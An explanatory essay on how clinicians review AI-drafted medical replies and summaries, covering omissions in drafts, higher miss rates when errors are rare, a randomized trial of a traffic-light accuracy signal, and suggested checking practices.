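| Share of replies containing | Clinicians | Models without guidance | Models with guidance |
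|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% | 26% |
| Questions about medication | 30% | 5% | 13% |
| A medical assessment | 34% | 89% | 94% |
| A treatment or testing plan | 19% | 82% | 79% |

Without guidance, the models almost never asked questions. They explained and recommended instead, which makes a reply look finished. Clinicians often held back their opinion until they knew more. Part of this difference may come from the study's design, because some of the clinicians wrote their replies for the study with the same list of content in front of them. But the difference is too large for that to explain much of it, and guidance brought the models much closer to the clinicians on questions about symptoms.

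*Use of a Medical Communication Framework* also found this weakness in a review of the drafts. Of 139 drafted replies to general messages, 52 fell short in gathering information and 42 did it well. The model had access to the patient's medications but not to the notes from earlier visits, so it could not have avoided some omissions of this kind.

The same problem is harder to deal with in visit notes, which some software now drafts from a recording of the consultation. Suppose the woman with pneumonia comes back a month later and mentions, on her way out, that she has fallen twice. Her doctor would probably notice an invented fall in the draft, but a note that leaves out the two real ones reads as a complete account of an uneventful visit. The doctor can catch the omission only by remembering the remark or replaying the recording, and by evening, after 20 other patients, she may barely remember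 the remark.

Rereading the draft will almost never reveal an omission, however much time the reviewer has. The reviewer needs something outside the draft to compare it with.

However, clinicians disagree about what to include, so not every omission from a draft is a mistake. Some clinicians in the Dartmouth study liked to tell patients what to do if they got worse, while others thought such instructions burdened patients more than they helped. For this kind of content, what one clinician wrote hardly predicted what another would write. The number of omissions counted therefore depends on who decides what a draft should contain.

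### Rare errors are easier to miss

Errors will become less common as models improve, which is good for patients, but reviewers will probably miss a larger share of those that remain. In studies of visual search, people look for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase. They miss a larger share of the targets when few of the images contain one. This seems to happen because they stop looking sooner and become less willing to report something that looks only slightly suspicious.

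The second habit can be rational. Suppose a doctor notices something odd in a sentence, and such oddities are r times as common in false sentences as in true ones. If a missed error costs as much as a needless check, she should investigate when

r > (1 − p) ÷ p

where p is the share of sentences that are false. If a fifth of them are false, r only has to exceed 4. If one in a hundred is false, r has to exceed 99, so the oddity must be about 25 times as telling before it justifies a look at the chart. Misses in medicine usually cost far more than needless checks, which lowers both thresholds, but the second remains about 25 times as high as the first.

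Biro and colleagues suggest that something like this may have happened in their simulation, with physicians becoming less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound. But four of the 18 drafts contained errors, and 22% is a high error rate. Hu and colleagues mention a study in which about 7% of GPT-4's drafts for simulated cancer patients could have led to severe harm or death. If errors are rarer in daily work than in the simulation, and if the findings about searching suitcases also apply to reading drafts, doctors in practice would miss more than two-thirds of the errors.

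Findings from baggage screening and from simulations with physicians may not apply fully to clinicians reviewing drafted documents. A false sentence may look exactly like a true one, whereas a weapon in a bag looks different from a hairdryer, so a clinician who reads more slowly may catch no more errors unless she also opens the chart. Physicians in a simulation may also be less careful than usual because no patient can be harmed, or more careful because they expect a trick.

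If the effect carries over, it changes what review is useful for. The figures below are invented and assume that a doctor spends three minutes on each of 1,000 drafts.

| | Older model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with a serious error | 100 | 10 |
| Share of errors she misses | 30% | 60% |
| Errors she catches | 70 | 4 |
| Errors that reach patients | 30 | 6 |
| Review time for each error caught | 43 minutes | 12.5 hours |

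Patients are much safer with the better model, although the doctor misses twice the share of its errors. Even if she checked nothing, ten errors would get through, compared with 30 for the worse model. So a rising miss rate alone is not a reason to prefer a worse model.

But the hospital would be wrong to keep calling her review the main safeguard, since she now spends 50 hours to catch four errors. It would make more sense for her to check only the riskiest statements, and for the hospital to look for other ways to find the remaining errors.

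### A traffic light next to the text

One such way is to tell the reviewer which outputs to be suspicious of. Qazi and colleagues tested this in a randomized trial, posted as a preprint in June 2026. In their earlier trial, ChatGPT advice with planted errors had lowered physicians' scores. In the new trial, 72 physicians with training in AI worked through six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

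The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also received a two-part nudge. The first part stated how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, which was meant to give physicians a realistic expectation. The second part showed a numerical accuracy rating and a traffic light in the matching color with each case. The researchers calculated the rating by averaging the output of three other language models from different families.

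Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the answers. Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole benefit came from the three cases with errors, the gain on those would be about 15 points.

The nudge is a traffic light that in effect adds a risk score to the text, showing physicians which recommendations most need checking.

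Everyone in the treatment group received both parts of the nudge, so the result doesn't show which part worked. A higher average score also doesn't show whether physicians rejected more of the bad advice or followed more of the good advice. A green light could have encouraged a hesitant physician to accept a correct diagnosis, which is useful but doesn't involve catching an error.

Errors may also have been easier for the traffic light to detect in the trial than they would be in a hospital. The researchers inserted the errors deliberately, so the other three models had no reason to make the same ones. When a model makes a mistake on its own, other models trained on similar text may make the same one and mark it green. The physician would then be worse off than with no signal, because the green light would give her a reason not to check.

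The trial tested diagnostic advice on short written cases, where the rating models could presumably use the same facts as ChatGPT. In a drafted document, a rating model would need the patient's latest blood test to judge a sentence such as "Kidney function remained normal". If the hospital gave all four models only the record from the first day, their outputs would agree that the kidneys were fine, even if a later test showed otherwise.

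### What reviewers can do

None of these studies tested a complete method for reviewing drafted documents. The only randomized test of a remedy was the nudge trial, which concerned diagnosis. The following advice is inferred from what seems to go wrong, and some of it is better supported than the rest.

A doctor should probably check the important facts against the record before she reads the draft for style. For the woman with pneumonia, the doctor would first find the current creatinine in the blood results and the current doses in the drug chart, then compare them with the summary. If she reads the summary first, she has a plausible account of the admission in her head before she sees the evidence, and she may start by fixing the wording because that is easiest. Some physicians edited Biro's faulty drafts but left the errors in, which shows that editing can take the place of checking.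 No experiment has compared the two orders, though, so this is a sensible guess.

It should also help reviewers to list, before opening the draft, what the document ought to contain. Five words may be enough for a discharge summary: diagnosis, kidneys, drugs, tests, follow-up. This is the only practice discussed here that deals directly with omissions, because it gives reviewers a list to compare the draft with. It also makes them form their own view first, and in the skin study there were signs that seeing the AI's answer first made physicians more likely to go along with it.

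The closest evidence comes from people who weren't clinicians. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded how 77 people from two universities used a chatbot to solve a quiz, summarize an article and plan a trip. The researchers had inserted plausible false information into the chatbot's answers. Participants who let little of it into their work tended to read the task carefully first and edit what they pasted. Those who accepted more of it often skipped the reading and copied whole sections.

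Reading the task first was correlated with catching errors, but it may not be the cause, since careful people may do both. Making a careless person read the task first might not turn her into a good checker. Some participants hesitated over a false answer, asked the chatbot about it, and then accepted it anyway. Doctors could make the same mistake if they check a draft by asking the model that wrote it whether it is right. Comparing the draft with the blood results is a better check.

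Seegmiller and colleagues suggest replacing some drafts with prompts. Instead of writing a reply about diet, the software would remind the physician to consider asking about symptoms or medication, and she would write the question herself. They propose this for the kinds of content on which clinicians disagree most, and they have not tested it. Prompts would save less time than drafts are supposed to, but they would make the physician think about pregnancy, which the draft did not mention.

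Hospitals should add few warnings to drafts. If 5% of drafts contain a serious error, a warning banner on every draft would be justified only 5% of the time, compared with 7.5% for the hypothetical drug alerts.

Warnings on single sentences could be even worse. Suppose 1,000 discharge summaries contain 40 statements each, and 50 of the 40,000 statements are seriously wrong. Even a checking program that flags 80% of the false statements and only 2% of the true ones would flag 40 false statements and about 800 true ones, so about 95% of its flags would be mistaken. If it flagged only statements about doses, kidney function and allergies that contradicted a value in the chart, it would miss some errors, but a much larger share of its flags would be worth checking.

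The research on alerts lets us infer that hospitals could recreate alert fatigue in this way, but none of these studies followed clinicians who had worked with flagged drafts for months. The nudge trial can't settle the question, because each physician saw only six cases and half of ChatGPT's recommendations were wrong, so a red light was likely to mark a real error. If drafts were nearly always right and red lights were usually mistaken, a doctor might after a year dismiss the lights as quickly as she now dismisses drug interaction warnings.
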